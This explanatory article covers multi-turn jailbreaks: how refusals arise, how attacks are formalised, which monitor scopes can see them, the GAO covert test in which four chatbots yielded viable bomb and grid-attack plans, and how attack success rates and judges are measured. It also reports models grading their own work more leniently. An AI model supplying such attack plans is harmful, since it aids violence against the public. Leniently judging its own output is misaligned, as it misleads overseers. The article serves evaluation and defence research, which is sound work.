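# Multi-turn jailbreaks of chatbots and models' ability to judge their own harmful answers

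## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and what is self-critique?

A chatbot answers messages using a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. A jailbreak gets the model to comply anyway, and a multi-turn jailbreak does so over several messages, none of which has to reveal the whole aim. Self-critique is a model's assessment of text that it wrote itself. Both are involved when a chatbot is jailbroken over a long conversation and then, if asked, labels its own answer dangerous.

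### How a chatbot conversation works

A language model does not retain a conversation between messages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless in its developer guide. To continue a conversation, the application sends the model the earlier messages, alternating between the user's and the model's, along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the transcript so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the old messages still go into the model, and OpenAI bills for them as input each time.

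A turn consists of a user message and the model's reply to it. The application adds the new message to the transcript of the conversation so far. The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one and appends it. These two steps repeat until the reply is complete. The reply appears on the user's screen and is added to the transcript, all of which the model processes at the next turn. A session is one such continuous conversation. What the model has already written in a session shapes what it writes later, as do the user's messages.

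Long sessions complicate this. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single request, which covers the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before replying. Google's developer page *Manage application history* advises selecting the relevant parts of a long history because of that limit, because longer inputs cost more, and because a very long history may draw the model's focus away from the latest question. So late in a session, a model may receive only part of the transcript. Its earlier reasoning may be missing too. OpenAI has a setting that lets developers carry reasoning over from previous turns, on models that support it. Without that setting, a model assessing its last answer has the answer but not the reasoning that led to it.

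### Why a refusal is a tendency and not a rule

A model trained only to predict text can write a refusal, but it doesn't do so reliably. Developers make refusals more reliable with further training. In the simplest version, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its internal numbers until refusals become more likely after such requests. This doesn't store a rule for the model to look up. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues showed in 2023 that mixing such pairs into ordinary training examples made models considerably safer without reducing their general ability.

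Models refuse requests outside the training set when they resemble the requests they were trained to refuse, but resemblance is an imprecise guide. One result is over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that the probability of refusing normal prompts rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training requests and called what was left "refusal triggers". Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were closer to these triggers, in the models' internal representations, than harmless requests that they accepted. The same dependence on resemblance suggests that models will fail to refuse harmful requests that look little like the ones in training. A message phrased as a follow-up in the middle of a long conversation is a plausible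 example.

Safety training can also be shallow in a more literal sense, changing little except how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training, token by token, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens of the reply, where refusals open with phrases like "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse if its reply starts with such a phrase, because texts that open that way tend to continue as refusals. Training a model to start with these phrases can therefore be enough to make it refuse.

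Later training methods have changed this 2024 finding somewhat. *FalseReject* (2025) repeated the measurement on models trained with examples of structured reasoning about whether a request is really harmful, and the divergence stayed high past the first five tokens. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that produce refusals, and their results are not easy to reconcile. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that attribute refusals mostly to a small part of the network, either 50 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in Llama models or 5% of neurons with over 90% of the causal effect. *SafeEvo* (2026) repeatedly extracted "refusal circuits", sets of components that suffice for refusing, from the same version of Llama-3-8B. Independent extractions shared only about a quarter of their components on average, which suggests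 several overlapping mechanisms, and the circuits drifted as safety training continued.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* credits Yeo and colleagues (2026) with separating refusal into recognising harm and acting on that recognition. This matters for self-critique because, if the two can occur separately, a model could recognise that a request is harmful, answer it anyway, and still label the answer correctly afterwards.

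Repeating the same request gives clear evidence that refusal is a matter of probability. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). A second model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 5.1% at temperature zero, where chance should play almost no part, to 23.6% at the highest setting.

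A little of the variation is noise in the grading, and much of it comes from requests whose harm is debatable. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to it agreed. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The models are also small by current standards, but a fixed rule would not have produced this pattern even in a small model.

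### From one message to many

A single-turn jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the research literature up to August 2026, defines a multi-turn jailbreak as one that involves either at least two queries and the target model's replies to them, or several coordinated conversations. It identifies 45 published methods that qualify. The definition excludes a single message containing an invented dialogue, in which the model wrote none of the replies.

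If a multi-turn jailbreak is defined by the number of queries, a tester who simply repeats the same request also meets the definition. Li and colleagues distinguish this from advancing an aim step by step, and their controlled comparisons favour the stepwise approach.

Their formal description covers many sessions at once; for a single session it reduces to a few lines. Before the first message, the history $H_0$ holds only what the developer put there, such as standing instructions, or nothing at all. At turn $t$ the tester sends a query $q_t$ and the target model $V$ (for "victim") returns a reply $r_t$:

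$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw. Given this query and the session up to the previous turn, many replies are possible, some likelier than others, and $r_t$ is the one that came out. The second equation adds the new query and reply to the history. A judge $J$, usually another model, then compares the reply with the target objective $T$, the harmful goal that the tester started with, and gives it a score $s_t = J(r_t, T)$. (In more elaborate tests the judge scores material gathered from several replies.) The test succeeds if

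$$s_t \geq \tau \quad \text{for some } t \leq N$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold score and $N$ the turn budget.

Suppose the judge scores replies from 1 to 5, the threshold is 4 and the budget is five turns. A session that scores 1, 1, 2, 4 ends at the fourth turn as a success. One that scores 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 is a failure, though a stricter reader might count the 3s as harmful. Because one reply at or above the threshold is enough, giving the same tester more turns can add successes but never remove any. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the budget and threshold are reported with it.

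The history term also distinguishes a multi-turn conversation from a series of separate questions. By the fourth turn, $H_3$ contains three of the model's own replies, each sampled randomly. Two sessions that open with the same message can therefore diverge at the first reply and remain different.

### What a safeguard can see

The judge is given $T$ at the start, an advantage that no safeguard in a working product has. Li and colleagues strictly distinguish the judge from the monitor, their term for the safety mechanism that a deployed system can apply, such as an output classifier (a separate model that inspects replies and can block them). A monitor has to infer from the messages themselves whether there is a harmful aim, and its chances of doing so correctly depend on how many of the messages it gets.

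A harmless example shows why. Maya is planning a surprise party for her flatmate Tom, who sometimes glances at her screen. She asks a chatbot which restaurants nearby can seat fifteen. Later she asks how long a lemon cake keeps, and then for a good excuse to get someone across town on a Friday evening. Tom could see any one of these questions and suspect nothing, but if he read the whole conversation he would know about the party. If Maya had asked each question in a new session, he would have to see all three sessions and realise that they were related.

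Li and colleagues name three scopes of observation that correspond to Tom's situations. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message or reply. A session-level monitor inspects the full history of one conversation. A cross-session monitor links several conversations, which may be separate chats that each contain part of the aim, or parallel versions of one chat in which a tester uses what happened in one to steer another. In most of the representative methods they tabulate, the aim unfolds within one session, so a session-level monitor can see the relevant messages, though it may not recognise them as part of a jailbreak. A monitor with a wider scope can still act before the conversation ends, by revising its estimate of the risk as each turn arrives and calling for closer review once the estimate is high enough.

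The target model receives the transcript as input at every turn, so it has session-level context without a separate system to provide it, at least until the application starts trimming the history. An output classifier that checks only the latest reply has much less context than the model it supervises.

### Four things that "self-critique" can mean

People use "self-critique" for several activities that can occur separately. Suppose a chatbot recommends a hiking route over a mountain pass that is closed for snow, and someone then asks it to review its answer.

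| Activity | What the model produces | What the hiker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A verdict that the answer is unsafe | The original route, unless some other part of the system acts on the verdict |
| Explaining | The reason: snow blocks the pass until June | The original route, and the reason if the system shows it |
| Revising | A new answer that goes through the valley | The new route alone, if the revision comes before sending; otherwise both |
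| Warning | An added line about checking conditions first | The original route with a caution attached |

In much of the technical literature, "self-critique" covers the whole sequence in which a model answers, criticises its answer and then rewrites it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces this to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which models evaluated outputs against written principles, and to Self-Refine, which turned the loop into a general method a year later. The sequence needs no extra training. *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025), for instance, uses only prompting for all three steps, aiming to make a model's answers more honest and helpful.

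Being good at one of these activities doesn't guarantee being good at the next. For example, a critique can be accurate without helping anyone improve the answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) criticizes earlier research for mostly training models to write critiques for evaluation, without regard to whether the critiques lead to better answers. Its method rewards a critique based only on how the revised answer compares with the first attempt.

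The survey's main objection to self-critique is that it is circular. Self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and a model that erred because it lacked knowledge will not gain that knowledge by rereading its answer. Jailbroken answers may be a partial exception, because the model quite possibly knows enough to recognize the harm but failed to act on that knowledge.

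Warnings also make failures harder to count. Larsen uses the label "partial" for replies that give limited information along with caveats or warnings, which made up 14.4% of the replies from Gemma 3 12B but only 6.5% of those from Qwen 3 8B. A grader with only two labels, refusal and compliance, would have to count all of these as one or the other. If they count as compliance, Gemma refuses 78.5% of the time and Qwen 92.5%. If they count as refusals, the figures are about 93% and 99%, and the gap between the two models shrinks by more than half.

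### The same session or a fresh one

Where the judging takes place also matters. A user can ask the model to judge its answer in the same session, or somebody can paste the answer into a new session and ask there. In the notation above, the judgement in the first case is a draw from $V(\cdot \mid q, H_t)$, where the history $H_t$ already contains the answer as the model's own reply. In the second case, the history is empty and the answer is part of the query $q$, as text from the user.

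Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built their experiments in *Self-Attribution Bias* on this difference, using code and tool actions rather than jailbroken answers. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model produces an item and rates it in the same reply. In the second, the item appears in an earlier reply and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the baseline, the item appears in a user message in a new context. The ten models tested tended to be more lenient when the transcript implied that the work was their own, while a plain statement of authorship had little effect by itself.

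In such a test, the model's "own" answer may be text it generated during the interaction, which Khullar and colleagues call on-policy evaluation. It may also be text that another model or a person wrote and a researcher presented as the model's earlier reply, which they call off-policy. The leniency was strongest on-policy, so a developer who tests a self-monitoring chatbot only on ready-made examples could overestimate how well it monitors itself.

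Judging a reply in a fresh session also has a drawback, which may be serious for multi-turn jailbreaks. Moving the reply into a new context removes the sign that the model wrote it, but it also removes the conversation. Unless the judge gets the whole transcript, it sees only a single turn, and a reply that is alarming only because of what the user asked three turns earlier may seem harmless.

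## What did deployed chatbots reveal when testers kept talking to them?

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tried to get plans for violent attacks from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used chatbots. All four refused some requests at first, but each supplied usable information in less than 12 hours. GAO reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November.

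The investigators used the chatbots as customers do. A researcher who sends requests straight to a model mainly tests the model's own tendency to refuse, while a customer also encounters any output classifiers, account checks and moderation rules that the company has added. The companies did not know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The results therefore describe how the complete products respond to a persistent stranger, but they do not show which layer of each product let the information through.

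### Two scenarios, four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire requested the GAO study. After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and replaced their names with letters in the results. The results therefore show that all four complied, but not which company's product produced which plan. *A Weak First Lock* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models of that spring.

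GAO got past the safeguards with techniques that it calls common, and it withheld the techniques and prompts to keep others from copying them. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. The company's representatives counted about a third of the replies as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful, FedScoop reported. Walsh granted that this almost showed off the safeguards, but the investigators had still got what they were after.

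The three thirds account for all the replies, so either the replies that mattered were a small remainder hidden by rounding, or the company had counted some of them as benign. OpenAI's reply to GAO fits the first explanation. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the replies failed by the company's own standard.

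A rate that low can still be too high for a long test. Suppose each reply has the same chance $p$ of breaking the policy, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one such reply among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 3/325$ and $n = 325$, this comes to about 95%. To bring it under 5%, the developer would have to reduce $p$ to roughly one reply in 6,300. The calculation is only an illustration, because replies in a real session depend on what came before. Still, it shows how a company can conclude from a set of chats that its safeguards nearly always work, while an auditor concludes from the same chats that they failed.

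The company and GAO may also be grading different things. A company that checks replies against its policies grades them one at a time, while GAO asked whether the information from a platform, taken together, was enough to plan and carry out an attack. Replies that would each pass, or nearly pass, an individual check can add up to a plan. GAO had also set what Li and colleagues call the target objective, so it knew the objective from the start, while the chatbot had to infer it.

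In its reply to GAO, OpenAI cited its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Under the Spec, a model should refuse when the available context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the model working out what the user wants. Walsh thinks current technology can't identify the motive behind a question. His test doesn't establish such a general claim, but it did produce four cases in which the products failed to act on the user's motive in time.

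### What the experts checked

In many jailbreak studies, another language model grades the answers. GAO used people instead. Its staff checked some of the claims by doing their own research, visiting sites and consulting experts, who also helped them decide which parts of the plans they could test safely. In an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Walsh said that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions for an explosive and confirmed that it would detonate. Experts also told GAO that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

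GAO's check was stronger than a model's grade, because a model can mistake a confident wrong answer for a dangerous one, but it was incomplete. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explains that GAO judged whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed. The auditors altered some verification steps for safety and did not test every instruction.

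They also found mistakes. Site visits showed that one map had roads in the wrong places and that, in another case, the chatbot had not accounted for walls. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Overall, GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

Walsh told Cybernews that the errors were confined to the grid scenario and that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were free of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The mistaken date seems to conflict with this. GAO's results table gives exact dates only for the two bombing platforms, so the error presumably came from one of them. Walsh may have meant the technical instructions, the part that the bomb squad commander reviewed.

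### How much four tests can show

GAO ran one test on each chatbot, but one success is enough to show that a determined person can get past a product's safeguards. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepts that people who try hard enough and lie about why they are asking can extract harmful material from a chatbot. The company added that it could not verify GAO's findings.

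Four tests provide very little evidence of how often the safeguards fail. Even if the four chatbots were interchangeable and the two scenarios equally hard, a true success rate of only 47% would produce four successes in four attempts about one time in twenty. For a single chatbot, one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate. Controlled studies with many goals and fixed budgets are better sources of success rates.

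These results also don't support a ranking of the chatbots. GAO tested two of them on one scenario and two on the other, so a difference between them could come from the product, the subject or luck. Anthropic made this objection in its letter and added that there were too few trials for statistical significance. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with both points and also accepted that its tests captured a single point in time.

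Twelve hours is an upper limit on how long this team needed, and it works like the turn budget $N$ in the previous section. GAO's table would give the same tick to a product that failed after ten minutes as to one that failed after an hour. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A less practised person might have taken longer or given up after the first refusals.

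SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it applies different moderation policies to different users and considers the paid, US-based accounts that GAO used a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If lower risk means lighter moderation, free users might have met more resistance, which would limit how far the result applies to Grok in general. But stricter moderation of free accounts would be a weak defence, because an attacker could get the lighter treatment by buying a subscription.

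### Older models and OpenAI's replay

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. It also cited its policy against generating content that enables dangerous activities and said it expects users to follow it, but the policy is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter from SpaceXAI, which said it had improved every layer of its technology, including the model's own refusals when a user hides a criminal aim. In Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson similarly said that the tests took place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT.

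Such claims are plausible, because companies replace their models every few months and an audit that runs from December to October will nearly always describe products people no longer use. But a newer model isn't necessarily safer, and most of the replies included no measurements.

OpenAI took the requests behind the 325 responses it had reviewed and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, its newer model. Astra generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives, as International Business Times UK reported, and it refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and GAO did not verify it in its report.

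The replay is reasonable evidence that those particular requests no longer work, but weaker evidence of what would happen if GAO's investigators came back. They wrote each message in response to what the older model had just written. If Astra refuses the third request, the recorded fourth no longer fits the conversation, and a live investigator would have written something else. OpenAI could avoid that problem by giving Astra the old transcript up to each request, but Astra would then be reading another model's replies as its own. Khullar and colleagues found that this off-policy setup is a poor guide to how models monitor themselves. Both versions also fix the tester's messages in advance, and persistent testers are hard to stop mostly because they can change course after a refusal. A new covert test of Astra, with people choosing each message, would be much more informative.

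The replay shows that OpenAI had the requests to work with. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked GAO for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the prompts would help other researchers check GAO's work, but it would also help people who wanted to misuse them. Giving each company the full record of the chats with its own chatbot, in confidence, would avoid most of that risk.

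### What the platforms did after the answers

The chatbots refused before giving harmful answers, and three platforms also took action afterwards. One suspended an investigator's account once the testing had ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. Scripps News reported that both platforms in the grid scenario had retroactively removed information. If those are the same two platforms, the suspended account was on a platform in the bombing scenario.

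The auditors could not establish whether the removals were safety measures or errors. However, GAO's results table has a single row for whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, and all four platforms have a tick there. A reader who sees only the table could take the removals for safeguards that worked late, when they may have been a fault in how the service stored its chats.

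A company might remove a passage because a model reread the conversation and recognised the harm in it, or because an output classifier or a member of staff flagged it. The passage could also have disappeared without being flagged. Users can't tell these cases apart because they see only that the text is gone, so the removals are not evidence that any of the chatbots recognised the harm in what it had written.

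The suspensions also came too late to keep the information from the investigators, who had already read the answers. Suspending an account can still stop the next request and give the company a reason to look more closely at the user, but in this case the test was already over.

### Short exchanges, expert transcripts and real users

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, tested ten chatbots with CNN in November and December 2025. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies people in AI skills, testers posed as thirteen-year-olds in Ireland and the United States and went through nine violent scenarios with two prompts each, collecting 720 responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped with planning in nearly every exchange. Claude refused 68% of the requests and discouraged violence in most of those refusals.

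Unlike GAO's test, this one measured how readily a chatbot helps somebody who simply asks and claims to be a child. Each scenario had only two prompts, which left testers little room to work around a refusal. The researchers classified replies by whether the chatbot helped or refused. They didn't need to check whether the help would have worked, whereas GAO made site visits and consulted the bomb squad commander to find that out.

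On the other hand, CCDH and CNN gave every chatbot the same scenarios, so their results can be compared. If the 720 responses were spread evenly, each chatbot gave 72, and Claude's 68% has a sampling error of about 11 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since replies within one scenario are likely to be similar, but it is still small compared with the gap between Claude and a chatbot that helped nearly every time.

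Claude discouraged violence in most of its refusals in the test by CCDH and CNN, but supplied attack information in GAO's test a few months later. The versions may have differed, but the results would be compatible even if they hadn't. CCDH and CNN measured the share of requests that a chatbot refuses when the tester asks and moves on, whereas GAO's investigators kept asking. A chatbot that refuses two requests in three looks fairly safe when testers move on, but it gives a persistent tester some usable information after a few attempts.

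Newspapers have added two other kinds of evidence. The New York Times reported on experts' transcripts in April 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported on real users' conversations in July. Experts can tell at once whether an answer in their own field is correct, which most testers can't. But their knowledge also helps them ask the right questions, so their transcripts are a better guide to what a chatbot will reveal than to what a beginner could get from it. Real users act on their own motives rather than ones invented for a test. In both cases, though, the chats that reach a newspaper are a selection, so nobody can work out from them how often chatbots give harmful answers.

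### Would the answers have helped an attacker?

The dispute between GAO and the companies is mostly about whether a person who received the chatbots' answers would be better able to carry out an attack than a person without them. Nobody seriously contests that the chatbots wrote things they should not have.

Anthropic put the objection in terms of uplift, meaning how much a user gains from a tool beyond what they could manage without it. As a difference between two probabilities:

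$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{chatbot}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no chatbot})$$

To measure how much a chatbot helps, a researcher would give two groups of similar people the same goal, the same amount of time and ordinary web search, but give only one group a chatbot. Success could mean producing a plan that experts judge viable. GAO had four cases with a chatbot and none without one. In its reply to Anthropic, GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its study.

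This leaves one of GAO's most quoted claims with little support. GAO states on its summary page that the information was not new, and that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The hours come from the test, but the weeks or months are an estimate, since the study had no comparison group doing the work without a chatbot. The estimate could well be right, because it takes a long time to find the relevant sources on an unfamiliar technical subject and work out which to trust, and a chatbot does a good deal of that in one reply.

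Because the information was already public, most of the help would have to come from selecting and combining it. OpenAI's objection is more damaging on this point than Anthropic's.

OpenAI complained that the report does not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk reported that the investigators had indeed assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

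Both statements can be true, but it matters who chose the relevant facts and fitted them together. If the chatbots did, they performed the work that GAO considers newly quick and easy. If experienced investigators did, a beginner with the same chatbot might have ended up with only disconnected facts. The full transcripts would show which description is closer for each platform.

GAO is also concerned that chatbots fill gaps in the knowledge of less skilled people. This concern is reasonable, but GAO's investigators did not represent such people. They could consult experts, and they found errors when they visited the sites. A beginner might have trusted the mistaken map or not known enough to ask a useful follow-up question. But beginners might also gain more than professionals because they have more gaps to fill. Researchers would have to test beginners to find out whether they gain more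 or less.

Even an accurate plan leaves the attacker with most of the physical work. MeriTalk reported GAO's caution that success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied, and Walsh told Cybernews that the AI can't go to the store for you. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. Homeland Security News Wire argues that how much a failed refusal matters also depends on defences outside the chatbot that could stop a plan from becoming an attack, and it considers most of those unfinished.

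## How often do multi-turn jailbreaks succeed in controlled studies?

Unlike GAO's four tests, a controlled study can give a success rate, because the researchers pursue many harmful goals and decide in advance how long testers may try and who grades the answers. In 2024, experienced testers working for Scale AI obtained harmful answers for between 52% and 88% of their goals, depending on the target model's defence. OpenAI reports that its 2026 model resists multi-turn jailbreaks better than its predecessors. Such results are hard to compare because small decisions about what to count can greatly change a success rate.

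### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which a test obtained an answer graded as harmful, within a stated budget. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for tests that allow several attempts per goal. With a turn budget and a threshold added, it becomes

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(r_{i,k,t},T_i)\geq\tau\ \text{ for some } k\leq K,\ t\leq N\big]$$

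The goals are $T_1$ to $T_n$. For each goal, a tester may start up to $K$ sessions of up to $N$ turns each, and $r_{i,k,t}$ is the reply at turn $t$ of session $k$ for goal $i$. As before, $J$ is the judge's score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The bold 1 is one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise, so each goal counts at most once, however many harmful replies the tester gets.

Suppose a team tests 50 goals and allows three sessions of five turns for each, so the model can write up to 750 replies. If the testers use every turn and 20 of the goals produce one harmful reply each, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%, although fewer than 3% of the replies are harmful. OpenAI's count of three bad responses in 325 differs from GAO's verdict on the whole platform in much the same way.

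Some researchers define the ASR differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful goals with a standard testing procedure, defines it as the percentage of test cases that produce the harmful behaviour. If one in ten test cases works for each goal, the ASR by this definition is 10%, while the share of goals with at least one success is 100%.

### The choice of goals

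HarmBench contains 510 goals, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote goals that break laws or norms and excluded requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. One hundred of the goals include background text that the request refers to, and the tested models complied considerably more often with these. Success was rarer on requests for copyrighted text, where an attack counts as successful if the output contains the protected text. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of goals as well as on the models.

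Poorly made prompt sets also distort measured success rates. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 prompts of AdvBench, an older set. A method that works on that one subject adds almost 5 percentage points to its success rate. They also found prompts in other sets that nobody could answer, and some that GPT-4 answers without any jailbreak.

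Their own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories that the major developers all prohibit. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that researchers can publish the models' answers without creating a new danger. A high score on StrongREJECT is evidence that a model's refusals fail, but it is hardly any evidence of uplift, which GAO and the companies disagreed about. HarmBench's contextual goals come closer to testing uplift. One of HarmBench's developers searched Google for 20 goals from each of three sets and found answers for half of the AdvBench goals but none of the contextual ones.

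### Turns, attempts and the length of a reply

Extra attempts can only add successes, so a comparison between two methods can depend on which one got more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested two automated methods on Vicuna-7B, an early open model. One embeds the request in fiction and initially got a single reply per goal. The other keeps rewording the request and could get up to 25. The rewording method had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When each method could get at most five replies, the fiction method led 66% to 16%.

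The second comparison also cut the rewording method from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. An automated method may also call other models to write its messages, so an equal number of replies doesn't mean equal effort. For human testers, researchers usually find a limit in minutes more natural, but minutes can't be converted into turns.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of a model's reply could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when researchers judged replies by searching for refusal phrases. This is presumably because a longer reply has more room for such a phrase. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

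### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and graded the results in three ways. The first was keyword matching, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed StrongREJECT's grading instructions.

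A method that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on which of the three judges scored the replies. It ranked first among the eight methods under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna replies that the classifier's selection step had picked, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

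Keyword matching was clearly too lenient, but neither of the other two judges was consistently stricter than the other. The classifier found no successes for the fiction method, while Qwen's success rate was 37.3%. Without independent labels for each reply, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't calculate how often each judge was wrong. In a separate test, they read the answers themselves and informally estimated a success rate of 42%, compared with 50% from Qwen and 100% from keyword matching.

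A judge can be right most of the time and still produce a misleading rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share of answers flagged is then

$$P(\text{flagged})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

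Suppose 10% of the answers are truly harmful, and the judge catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 15% of the rest:

$$0.95\times0.10+0.15\times0.90=0.095+0.135=0.23$$

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge flags 95% of the harmful answers and 15% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then 23%, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. If the developer halves the true rate to 5%, the measured rate falls only to 19%, and it would still be 15% for a model that gave no harmful answers. Researchers who know both of the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate as $(0.23-0.15)/(0.95-0.15)=0.10$, but they need human labels to learn those rates.

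The correction also fails if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of replies than on others. In that case, the judge can rank a less effective method above a more effective one.

The problem grows in a multi-turn test because one flagged reply is enough for the whole session to count as a success. If the judge from the example grades five harmless replies and its errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags at least one is $1-0.85^5$, or about 56%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a milder case, in which the judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless replies but has 50 chances to do so per goal. Even if no attack succeeded, that judge would count about 39.5% of goals as successes.

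Real errors within one conversation are probably correlated, so they would accumulate more slowly than this. Still, a judge that performs well on single replies may grade long sessions poorly, so researchers should validate it on whole sessions before relying on it.

### Grading how useful an answer is

StrongREJECT's judge takes into account both whether the model refused and how much the answer would help:

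$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge marks "refused" as 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5. The program then rescales both ratings to a 0–1 scale. A rambling reply that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scores 0, the same as a refusal. Ratings of 3 and 3 give 0.5, and ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so only the 0.625 reply would count, although the two differ by a single point on one rating.

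Souly and colleagues had five people grade 1,361 replies and compared their median ratings with those of nine automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the replies an average of 0.48 higher than the human ratings. StrongREJECT's judge and HarmBench's classifier were each off by about 0.01.

Keyword matching inflated success rates and, more seriously, ranked jailbreak methods badly. The correlation between its ranking and the human ranking was −0.39, so it tended to put the methods that people found less effective near the top. Choosing at random would have served a developer better than using this ranking to decide which weakness to fix first.

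The reason seems to be that many jailbreaks make the answer worse while preventing a refusal. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreak methods to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. The methods best at preventing refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions.

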